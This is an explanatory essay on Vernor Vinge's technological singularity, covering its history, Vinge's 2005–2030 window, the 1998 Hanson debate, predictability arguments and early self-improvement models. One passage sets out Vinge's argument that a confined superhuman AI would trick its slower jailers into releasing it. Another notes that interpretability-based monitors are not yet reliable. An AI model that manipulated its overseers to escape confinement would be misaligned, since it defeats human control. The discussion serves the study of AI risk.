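# Vernor Vinge's singularity and whether people alive today will see it

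## What Vinge claimed and the dates he gave

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology produces an intelligence greater than any human's, after which people can no longer predict or understand what happens. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the idea its best-known form and predicted when it would happen. He taught at San Diego State University until 2000, and three of his novels won the Hugo Award, a major science-fiction prize.

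Vinge capitalised "Singularity" when he meant his own event, and the capital is worth keeping because other writers have used the word for different things. In his sense, the Singularity happens when greater-than-human intelligence comes into existence and the models by which people understood the world then fail. Unaided humans, whose minds no technology has enhanced, lose their grasp of events, but Vinge thought that some people might become superhuman themselves.

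### Before Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote for John von Neumann, his friend of some twenty-five years. Von Neumann was a founder of game theory and an early designer of electronic computers. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. This is a single sentence in a long article, and it does not concern intelligent machines. Ulam gave no date for the conversation and did not make clear which of the two men chose the word. Both knew it from mathematics, where an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to practically every value, so that it approaches no limit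 there, not even infinity.

Alan Turing had raised that possibility in 1951. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes his expectation that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. It traces the idea of machine intelligence improving itself to a 1959 text by the statistician I. J. Good, who named it six years later. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

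Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems building better AI systems. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good opened his essay with the claim that human survival depended on building the machine early. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth, he wrote that it would transform society in an unimaginable way. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build it within the twentieth century. That date was a separate judgement, because the argument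 about design leaves open how long each round of improvement takes.

Vinge came to the subject as a novelist who found that he could not imagine the future in the detail his work required. In a 2001 interview quoted in the *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He argued there that if anyone ever built a human-equivalent intelligence, the creative impetus would soon stop coming from human beings, and what followed would be in some sense unknowable. He repeated the argument in a column of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, where he compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the column as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".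 The column gives no year for the transition, only the word "soon" and a remark that a writer who wanted an intelligible story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back. That remark implies an outer limit of about a century.

### The argument of 1993

Ten years later, at VISION-21, a symposium held by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, Vinge presented the paper that made the idea famous. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) opens by claiming that the world is on the edge of a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. The cause would be the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence, which he thought could happen in four ways. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a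 single superhuman entity. The interface between a person and a computer might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the user superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain directly. Having several routes made him more confident, since any one of them would be enough.

Vinge called the routes that start from human beings Intelligence Amplification. He thought they were very likely easier than pure AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. He wrote that even in 1993, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He thought the Internet was moving fastest of the projects he listed under this heading, and that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

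Vinge based his timing on hardware, because the first three routes depend in large part on better computers. Computer performance had followed what he called an "amazingly steady curve" for decades, but researchers disagreed about how much more powerful computers had to become to match the brain. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. By Vinge's account, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that machines would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the machines could be ten billion times too weak.

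The spread makes a large difference to the predicted date. If performance doubles every two years, a thousandfold increase takes twenty years and a ten-billionfold increase takes about sixty-six. Vinge's dates fall just inside Moravec's range, but he showed no calculation connecting the two. He also expected the software to be tricky to develop, with many false starts, so that thinking machines would arrive only after hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain.

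Vinge used an analogy with evolution to explain the runaway that would follow. Natural selection solves problems by testing solutions in the world itself, which takes generations. Humans can run a "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speed, he argued, would open a similar gap between themselves and us. Progress driven by them would be much faster, and he saw no reason why it should not include creating even more intelligent entities in even less time. Vinge credited this loop to Good, but thought Good had stopped short of the disturbing implication that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

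Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible at all, no one could prevent it. He argued that the economic, military and even artistic advantages of every advance in automation are so compelling that outlawing such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He believed this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. His claim is a judgement about incentives, as he did not examine whether rivals might agree to stop and check on one another. The singularity could also be inevitable and still miss his dates, for example if a ban delayed it by fifteen years and then collapsed.

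Vinge also saw weaknesses in two possible safeguards. The first, proposed by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, was to confine the superhuman device, examine its results, and use those safely. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would live through a year in about half a minute of the masters' time, and after some years of thought would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. The second safeguard was to build rules into the machine's mind, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than one without them, and that people competing with one another would then favour the dangerous version.

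The prisoner in the house is an example of what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind of roughly human quality that runs faster. Strong superhumanity differs in kind. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that even a thousand years of dog time would produce any human insight. He admitted that he could not say precisely what the strong form would be like, but he believed that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity start from it. The weak form matters more for the date, because once someone has a human-equivalent mind in software, faster or more plentiful hardware is enough to produce it. The strong form needs a better design, and nobody knows how long that would take.

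### "Within thirty years" and the 2005–2030 window

Vinge gave two different dates for the singularity in the same paper. In the abstract he wrote that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", and that the human era would end shortly after. The thirty years ended in March 2023, counting from the symposium on 30 and 31 March 1993.

Vinge repeated the figure in the body of the paper and then made it more specific. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. A forecast with no fixed date can be pushed back each year and never be proved wrong. To avoid that ambiguity, Vinge named years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

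Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 excludes roughly the first twelve years after 1993 and ends seven years later than the abstract's thirty-year limit. The window is for the event itself, while the abstract refers to the means of creating superhuman intelligence. Vinge said only that he would be surprised if the event fell outside the window. He gave no probability and named no most likely year, so the midpoint, around 2017, is not his median forecast (the date by which a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of having happened). A reader might interpret "I'll be surprised" as 80 or 90% confidence, but that would be the reader's estimate. As of early December 2026, the window has a little over four years left.

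Vinge also suggested a longer horizon in an interview, *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995). Offered an imaginary round trip through time, he chose to go fifty years ahead. He said that if his ideas were true, the Singularity would have happened by then, and if they were false, fifty years would probably be enough to show in detail why. Taken literally, this allows for a Singularity as late as 2045. But he was explaining his choice of destination, and his later statements all return to 2030.

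### The signs he told people to watch for

In the 1993 paper, Vinge described symptoms that should appear as the Singularity approached. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving the truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite, until the old predictions of technological unemployment finally came true. Ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would quickly become commonplace. When he began writing, an idea took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the lead time seemed to him more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Science-fiction writers already had difficulty seeing past a certain point, and this difficulty would spread to other creative work. The Singularity itself would become a commonplace idea. Critics of machine intelligence would continue to get good press for as long as the hardware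 fell short of the brain.

He set no threshold for any of these signs, so it is hard to judge whether they have appeared. He thought the triggering event would probably come as a surprise despite them, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it, and that events would then move faster than in any earlier technical revolution.

He was more definite about what would happen if the singularity never came. If the brain was vastly more powerful than most people at the workshop supposed, or if Roger Penrose's and John Searle's philosophical arguments against thinking machines were sound, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work needed to keep improving it. The world would have very powerful computers, but none would ever "wake up". People would probably see the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of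 progress.

By 2003 he had come to think that he had left out the best objection. A reprint of the essay, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, carries notes he added that year, and in one of them he gave the strongest argument against the Singularity as a failure of software: the hardware may be sufficient while nobody manages to organise the parts into anything superhuman. He turned this into a half-joking law, a counterpoint to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In his version the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system, *E*, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, *H*:

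*E* = *k* log *H*, where *k* is a constant.

Under that rule, each doubling of the hardware improves the software by the same amount. Going from a thousand units of computing power to two thousand brings as much improvement as going from a million to two million. Exponential growth in hardware would then produce only linear growth in what machines can do, with no runaway. He advised people to watch the fate of large software projects and progress in applying biological models to massively parallel systems. Artificial neural networks are an example of the second.

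### What he said afterwards

In his 2003 notes, Vinge called his original range of dates "still" reasonable. He also asked how long the transition itself would last, which the original paper had hardly discussed. A hard takeoff would lead to superhuman control within a few hundred hours, while a soft takeoff would take decades, perhaps more than a century. He thought that people could plan for a soft takeoff, but that a hard one would be like an avalanche. His worst case was an arms race between two states in which the last few hours decide everything.

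He returned to this in two talks in 2005, with shorter figures. In April, in *Hardware Trends and Software Futures* (Vinge, 2005), a talk at a computing conference, he warned against trusting any single grand projection, including his own, and offered four scenarios. In one, semiconductor technology fails everywhere at once. In another, hardware levels off and programmers live with old software forever. The third is the Singularity, and the fourth is a state that uses computing for total law enforcement. He thought the Singularity was the most likely of the scenarios that were not disasters. In September, Vinge (2005) described a soft takeoff as lasting years, with its beginning and end perhaps "a matter of debate", and a hard one as lasting perhaps less than a hundred hours, without obvious warning. He called the hard version plausible, even likely. In a 2008 essay that Gizmodo quoted, he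 based this on how fast malicious computer code can spread and on early humans, who changed their surroundings far faster than other animals could. Both are analogies, not measurements of how quickly an AI system can improve itself.

The soft version of the prediction is hard to check. If a transition lasts ten years and has no clear beginning, reasonable people could disagree in 2030 about whether it has happened.

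In a February 2007 lecture, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which software projects meant to exploit new hardware fail so badly that their owners have to abandon them. Demand for faster chips then falls, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends although no physical barrier is in sight. Simple, regular components such as data storage are the last to stagnate. He pictured elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes in 2040 asking where the Singularity was. He then sketched three long futures: a return to nuclear confrontation, a peaceful golden age with a smaller population, and an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, which he found much more plausible than the golden age. He told his audience that he still regarded the Singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. Vinge was asked afterwards about the dangerous interval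 in which AI systems would be clever enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to keep it around, and he said it would last "about four hours".

"Non-catastrophic" is a change from 1993. In the 1993 paper, Vinge said without conditions that he would be surprised if the Singularity fell outside his window. His later statements assume that civilisation avoids a disaster first, and he considered several disasters plausible. For example, a forecaster who gives the Singularity a 90% chance by 2030 if there is no disaster, and a disaster a 20% chance, gives the Singularity a 72% chance overall. These figures are only an illustration, as Vinge never gave any.

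The last of these talks to mention the window was in July 2010. When friends asked whether things were on schedule, Vinge (2010) answered yes, "with the time schedule shown above", meaning 2005 to 2030. By then he had added a route he called Digital Gaia, in which sensors and processors scattered through every object on Earth become intelligent together. He also now thought the closest precedent might be the Cambrian Explosion, the burst of new animal forms about half a billion years ago, because several kinds of mind could appear at once. He noted that hardware still seemed to be on Moravec's curve. Vinge died on 20 March 2024, aged 79, a year after the thirty-year period in his abstract ended and more than six years before the end of the window.

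His definition also changed. In 1993 he defined the event as the creation of "greater than human intelligence", without saying how much greater or at what. In 2007 and 2010 he wrote of creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". A machine that outdoes every mathematician but is poor at, say, running a company or writing a novel arguably meets the earlier definition but not the later one. Much of the current disagreement about how close the Singularity is comes from people using different definitions.

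### Three things people call a singularity

Von Neumann's singularity, as Ulam reported it, is the point at which accelerating technological change prevents ordinary life from continuing as before. The evidence for it is long-run data on population, output or computing power. Good's intelligence explosion is a causal mechanism, and the relevant evidence is whether AI systems speed up the development of better ones. As a novelist in 1983, Vinge was troubled by a limit of prediction, a date past which nobody can tell a believable story. Why that limit should exist is more a philosophical question than a statistical one.

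The three need not occur together. Technology might accelerate for another century without producing a mind greater than a human one. Vinge thought this would give people "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", but he would not call it the Singularity because he considered superhumanity its essence. A superhuman machine might also appear and then improve only slowly, if each new generation proved much harder to design than the one before. That would satisfy the first half of Vinge's definition without an intelligence explosion. A large nuclear war would invalidate most forecasts without producing any greater intelligence. Vinge's Singularity combines the creation of a superhuman mind with the limit of prediction, and he expected the explosion to lead quickly from the first to the second.

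"Singularity" also has a mathematical sense. An equation has a finite-time singularity if its solution goes to infinity at a definite date. When Kelly suggested this meaning to Vinge in 1995, Vinge talked instead about the rise of humans among the animals, and in his September 2005 talk he said that a singularity is "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". The "exponential runaway" of his 1993 paper would not produce a finite-time singularity, because an exponential curve, however steep, has a finite value at every date. A formula that goes to infinity in a particular year is therefore at most indirect evidence about the Singularity.

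### The milestones that stand in for it

Almost nobody forecasts the Singularity as Vinge defined it, because no test could establish that human models of the world have failed. Forecasters instead ask about milestones that people can at least try to observe, and these differ in how close they are to the Singularity.

Most surveys ask about human-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the interview with Kelly, Vinge called the step from machines as smart as humans to smarter ones "only a small leap" that would follow soon. On that view, the surveyed milestone comes slightly before the Singularity. But the survey definition also covers physical work and requires machines to be cheap, which have little to do with intelligence. An AI that out-thinks every human but is too expensive to replace a plumber would not meet this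 definition and could still bring about the Singularity, so the milestone may also come well after it.

Automated AI research is a narrower target and the closest to Good's mechanism. The usual threshold is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning that a company would rather rely on the AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. Such a system might be mediocre at everything else. It would normally come before Vinge's event, and how long before depends on whether research without people speeds up or gets stuck as the problems grow harder.

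Top-expert-dominating AI, which at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is nearly the same threshold as Vinge's. Because such systems can run fast and in many copies, reaching it would already amount to weak superhumanity. Superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, lies beyond Vinge's threshold, so a forecast for it gives a late date for the first half of his event, the creation of a greater-than-human mind. All of these milestones concern AI alone. Vinge also listed other routes, and if a brain interface or a network of people and machines got there first, the Singularity would arrive before any of the AI milestones that forecasters track.

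## Could unaided humans understand what comes after?

The milestones that forecasters track all concern the first half of Vinge's definition, the creation of a greater mind. The second half is that people's models of the world stop working. Vinge supported this second claim mostly by analogy and later softened it. It also matters for the date, because people might be unable to recognise an event that none of them could understand.

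### The argument and what it assumes

Vinge first met this problem as a writer. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) was about a chimpanzee with amplified intelligence, and the important sequel would have been about the first amplified human. When he tried to write something like it, John Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, replied: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge law*, an online article that reproduces Vinge's recollection, gives the general rule that characters cannot be much smarter than their authors, because an author would have to be that smart to know how such a character would think. Vinge advised other writers to keep their supermen offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise. By 1993 he thought that writers of technically careful science fiction had run into "an opaque wall across the future".

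Vinge used a comparison with animals to argue that nobody, novelist or not, could understand what comes after the singularity. He wrote in 1993 that superhuman minds would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He remarked elsewhere that Mark Twain could predict television but no dog ever could. He also argued that extra time to think would not help, using the example of a dog's mind running at high speed.

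Vinge never laid out his argument in steps, but it needs at least four premises. The first is that some thoughts are beyond a human mind however long it works, as algebra is beyond a dog. The second is that the new minds are far enough above ours to have such thoughts. The third is that those thoughts determine what happens in the world. The fourth is that nobody can predict what a mind will bring about without being able to think as it does.

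Vinge had another reason to doubt that unaided humans could understand what comes after, and it does not depend on ranking minds by intelligence. Superhuman minds would probably communicate much faster than speech and writing allow, so they could copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. He thought that human ideas of good and evil assume separate minds that communicate slowly, and would not fit such a world. His argument gives a reason to expect that world to be strange, but it also describes part of it in ordinary English. In a 1996 essay, Vinge even offered models for how such minds might compete: bacteria, which trade genes across species, and corporations, whose knowledge can survive their failure.

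### Prediction, understanding and control

Discussions of the Singularity often treat three claims as one: that people cannot predict what follows it, that they could not understand it even if someone explained it, and that they could not control it. Each can be true without the others. Meteorologists understand storms well but cannot forecast one a month ahead. Astronomers can predict eclipses to the second but cannot change them. Brewers controlled fermentation for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive.

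Vinge's illustrations support different claims too. The novelist's difficulty is about prediction, the dog is about understanding, and the prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers is about control. The jailers might easily understand his escape plan if somebody explained it to them.

Some limits on prediction would apply even to a superhuman mind. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, the research group AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Nobody can measure the starting position more finely than the width of an atom, and after twelve bounces an error that small grows as large as the disks.

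### Hanson's discussion in 1998

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* collects the thirteen comments he received and Vinge's reply. Two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Vinge remarked that his audiences usually doubted whether anyone could build a human-equivalent mind. These commentators mostly objected instead to his claim that what follows the singularity is unknowable.

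Vinge had likened people facing superhumans to goldfish facing people. Hanson replied that a goldfish does not understand us because it cannot think abstractly about anything. He argued that humans, because they have general language, can follow an account of minds quite unlike their own, at least in outline and perhaps slowly. If he is right, humans have already crossed a threshold that dogs and goldfish have not reached.

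The reply is strong against the claim that some thoughts are out of our reach in principle, but weaker in practice. A mind that runs a million times faster than a human one does more than 2,700 years of thinking in a day. An unaided human might be able to understand each page of its notes but would have time to read only a tiny fraction of them, so people could lose track of events without encountering any idea they couldn't understand.

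Whether unaided humans could understand what comes after also depends on how far the new minds surpass ours. A mind slightly better than the best human's need not be more baffling than a brilliant colleague. The future would become unknowable as soon as such a mind was created only if much greater minds followed almost at once, which depends on how fast the intelligence explosion runs.

Other contributors doubted that superhuman thoughts would determine everything. The philosopher Max More pointed out that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and cooperation, and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that well-established results in physics and computer science, such as the apparent impossibility of signalling faster than light, limit any mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected that if many independent minds competed,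 economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. He also thought that, barring a serious mistake, the first superintelligence would keep the values its creators gave it, so anyone who knew those values could predict roughly where the world was heading.

Hanson reasoned from selection as well. Whatever such minds think about, those that gain resources and copy themselves will come to outnumber the rest. Hal Finney, a programmer, used insects to defend this sort of limited prediction. A butterfly has no idea what a human being is, but it treats large animals as a danger and is right often enough. Lice and cockroaches have done well among us with equally crude models. But the insects that thrive around people are the ones whose instincts happened to suffice, and people have wiped out other species whose instincts had served them for millions of years. An economist who infers that competing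 minds will not waste resources for long still cannot tell whether those minds will leave any for us.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He reduced his position to two points, that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". His intuition still favoured the stronger version. But over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman is no deeper than a person and a vast unconscious machinery gives it extraordinarily good intuition. People can imagine such a creature fairly well, since most of their own mental work is unconscious too.

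Hanson had also complained that "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped clever people from thinking past a certain point. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who enforced it. Vinge answered that he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that in a soft takeoff such speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

In a post of 7 September 1998, Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and turned to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that a billion years of progress could produce a world we can hardly picture, and that Vinge's radical claim was that a few years would be enough. Hanson took Vinge to assume that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become far faster in the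 twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress. Neither objection is decisive, because the computers of 1998 could not do research by themselves. But Vinge had answered with the same evolutionary analogy he used in 1993, which gives no figure for how much faster progress would become.

### Predicting the win without the moves

The remaining premise is that predicting a mind requires matching it. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had taken part in the 1998 discussion, sorted singularity thinkers into schools and named Vinge as the advocate of one he called the Event Horizon. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, a later forum post, quotes the school's strong claim that you must play at the chess computer Deep Blue's level to know where it would move, and so the future after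 the creation of smarter minds is "absolutely unpredictable".

The part about moves is correct. Anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play equally well by copying them. So when its programmers made it better at chess than themselves, they gave up the ability to predict its exact moves, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains. The conclusion does not follow, because there are other things to predict besides moves.

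In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart, and he would guess the same move for either in any given position. Yet he confidently predicts that Kasparov will win, and a draw or a loss would count against that prediction. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can predict that the car will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns, provided he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads.

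*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, makes the point more precise by comparing Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose that Deep Blue has twenty legal moves and an observer, having no better idea, gives each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with the same probabilities the observer assigns to Deep Blue's. On every turn his forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet he expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move suggests that Deep Blue has found something good that he missed, but the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. He could derive the result of the game from his beliefs about each move if he had unlimited computing power, but without it, he knows something about the result that his forecasts of individual moves don't include.

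The method is harder to apply outside chess. The rules of chess fix Deep Blue's goal, but people might not know what a superhuman mind wants. They could still infer some things about it. Someone who found a well-made alien machine could recognise cables that carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. The board also limits what a chess program can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice who cannot imagine everything a strong program might play, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. Nobody could rule out actions so confidently for a mind that acts in the wider world.

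The forecast also depends on the players being unequal. If Kasparov plays someone as good as he is, we can't predict the winner from his strength. If several superhuman minds had conflicting aims, people would likewise be unable to predict which would prevail, and could base their forecasts only on the coarser constraints from economics and selection.

### What people could follow in 2026

Following a solution is usually easier than finding one. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. In 2026 AI systems settled one well-known problem after another, and mathematicians were reading solutions they had failed to find.

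On 26 October OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. According to the hypothesis, every method of solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

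Three weeks earlier, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams had published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which gives slightly faster methods for two basic tasks: finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and finding the shortest routes between all points of a network. For the first task, the exponent in the running time falls from 2 to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note on the write-up that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened the proof.

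This took much more than checking, because people can't shorten a proof and derive more from it without seeing which parts are essential. So for these two results, people could understand what a machine had found once they had it in writing. But it was an easy test. A proof is designed to explain, and each of its steps either follows or does not, whereas a business strategy or a political plan has no such steps to check. The readers were also leading experts, who may have had AI help of their own.

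The refutation also complicates Nielsen's suggestion that we can use computer science to work out what even a dominant AI could never do. Only proven limits are safe for this purpose. A forecaster who had treated the Exponential Time Hypothesis as such a limit would have been shown to be wrong by the end of October.

The volume of AI-generated work is another difficulty. The Princeton mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, describes OpenAI's release of hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts on a single day, 6 October. If a specialist needed only three days for each, three hundred would take 900 working days.

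Klainerman also separates knowing that a theorem is true from knowing why. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then related the question to the symmetries of the solutions. His theory transformed algebra, and mathematicians mostly forgot Abel's proof. A machine that proves a theorem by checking a huge number of cases might show people that it is true but give them little insight into why. Human proofs can also be hard to follow. One in Klainerman's own research area, the stability of black holes, runs to well over two thousand pages.

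Understanding what a system produces is also different from understanding the system. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, moved away from trying to explain them fully. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its models are based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

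People have no complete account of the human brain either, yet they predict one another fairly well. But they rely on a shared nature and long experience, as the passenger on the way to the airport did. If researchers could reliably read a model's goals, they could forecast outcomes much as Yudkowsky does for Kasparov, even with most of the mechanism unexplained.

On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted governments to cap the gap between machine and human intelligence so that people could still follow events and "make good predictions about the future" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He added that people may find it harder to control what they do not understand. He also called for limits on how fast and how far AI systems improve themselves, but did not expect these limits to last forever because he thought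 people would get smarter.

Altman thus accepts something close to Vinge's milder claim but thinks people can choose whether it comes true. Vinge argued that competition would defeat any such restraint. The limit would also need an agreed measure of how far a machine's intelligence exceeds a person's, and none exists. Vinge's claim would not apply to people who used technology to become smarter, since it covers only unaided humans.

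### Whether a witness would recognise it

A greater-than-human mind would first exist in a particular place, perhaps a laboratory that kept dated records, and everyone elsewhere would find out later. Vinge thought its arrival might surprise even the people in the room, and he imagined one of them protesting afterwards, "We were just tweaking some parameters".

People's models would fail when their forecasts went wrong. This would happen earlier for some people than for others, so the failure would have no single place or moment. Alexander Chislenko, one of the commentators in 1998, thought it had already happened to most people, since they had no working model of the technological society around them.

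Chess suggests how people could recognise a greater mind without understanding it. If machines kept succeeding where people had tried and failed, by methods that experts had not foreseen, observers could infer a greater intelligence from the results alone. This works best when someone has stated the aim in advance, as with an open problem in mathematics. If nobody knows the aim, there may be nothing to recognise. In his 1998 reply, Vinge allowed that people might see the new creation as "just another force of nature" rather than as an intelligence. He also offered a sign that is easier to check: the most effective research organisations would no longer be short of scientists and engineers. That would show that the Singularity was developing, but not when it would arrive.

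Prominent people already describe humanity's position differently. Klainerman quotes Elon Musk, who said in February 2025, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity", and Altman, who thought in June 2025 that humanity was already past it. In December 2026 Altman spoke of being "on the eve of the singularity". Taken literally, the black-hole image makes these remarks compatible, because a traveller crosses the horizon before reaching the singularity. A traveller falling into a large enough black hole also notices nothing special at the horizon. As Sanders notes, the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, and Altman gave no date.

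A person could live through the Singularity and be unable to say when it happened, especially in a soft takeoff. A hard takeoff would be easier to date, if anyone survived it. An estimate of who will live to see the Singularity therefore has to count everyone alive when a greater-than-human mind first exists, whether or not they notice at the time.

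## What the mathematics of self-improvement says about timing

Vinge expected each new mind to design a better one in less time, but he never worked out how much less. Other people have since modeled this process mathematically. None of their models gives a calendar date by itself, because each calculates only the time from when machines can do the research that improves machines until progress becomes very fast or, in theory, infinite.

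### Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil

Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that machines of equal ability then take over the engineering. After the first doubling the machine engineers work twice as fast, so the second takes one year. The third takes six months and the fourth takes three. The waits add up to

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, tells the example in this form and credits it to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory.

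The original version, by Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, includes a budget. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with *c* = 1 when the AI share begins to grow. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the yearly spending on AI researchers. At *R* = 1 and the starting prices, a year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human community. Then

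*dc/dt* = *Rx* and *d*(ln *x*)/*dt* = 0.173*c*.

The first equation describes money buying researchers, and the second describes researchers making computing cheaper. The constant 0.173 makes the cost halve every four years when *c* = 1, Solomonoff's estimate of the trend in 1985. Together, the equations send *c* to infinity after about four and a half years if *R* = 1, eleven years if *R* = 0.1, and twenty-one and a half if *R* = 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

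Solomonoff also put dates on the model. He guessed that hardware with the power of one brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so the equivalent of ten thousand brains cost a hundred billion. At the rate prices were falling, that hardware would be a thousand times cheaper in forty years, costing a hundred million dollars in 2025. Spending ten million a year from then on would reach the "infinity point" around 2036. But the software had to exist first, and he thought the critical bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which he put anywhere from one to fifty years away. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid near that point, and instead expected a scientific community at least a hundred times larger.

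Hans Moravec, whose hardware estimate Vinge had reported in 1993, left money out of his model. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge, *W*, multiplies computer speed, *V*, so that *V* = *e^W*. If people add to *W* at a steady pace, *V* grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the work instead, knowledge grows at the rate *dW/dt* = *V*, and *V* becomes infinite at a definite date. In his most realistic case, people keep working while computers gradually overtake them (*dW/dt* = 1 + *V*). *V* still becomes infinite at a definite date, but for a long time its growth looks like an ordinary exponential.

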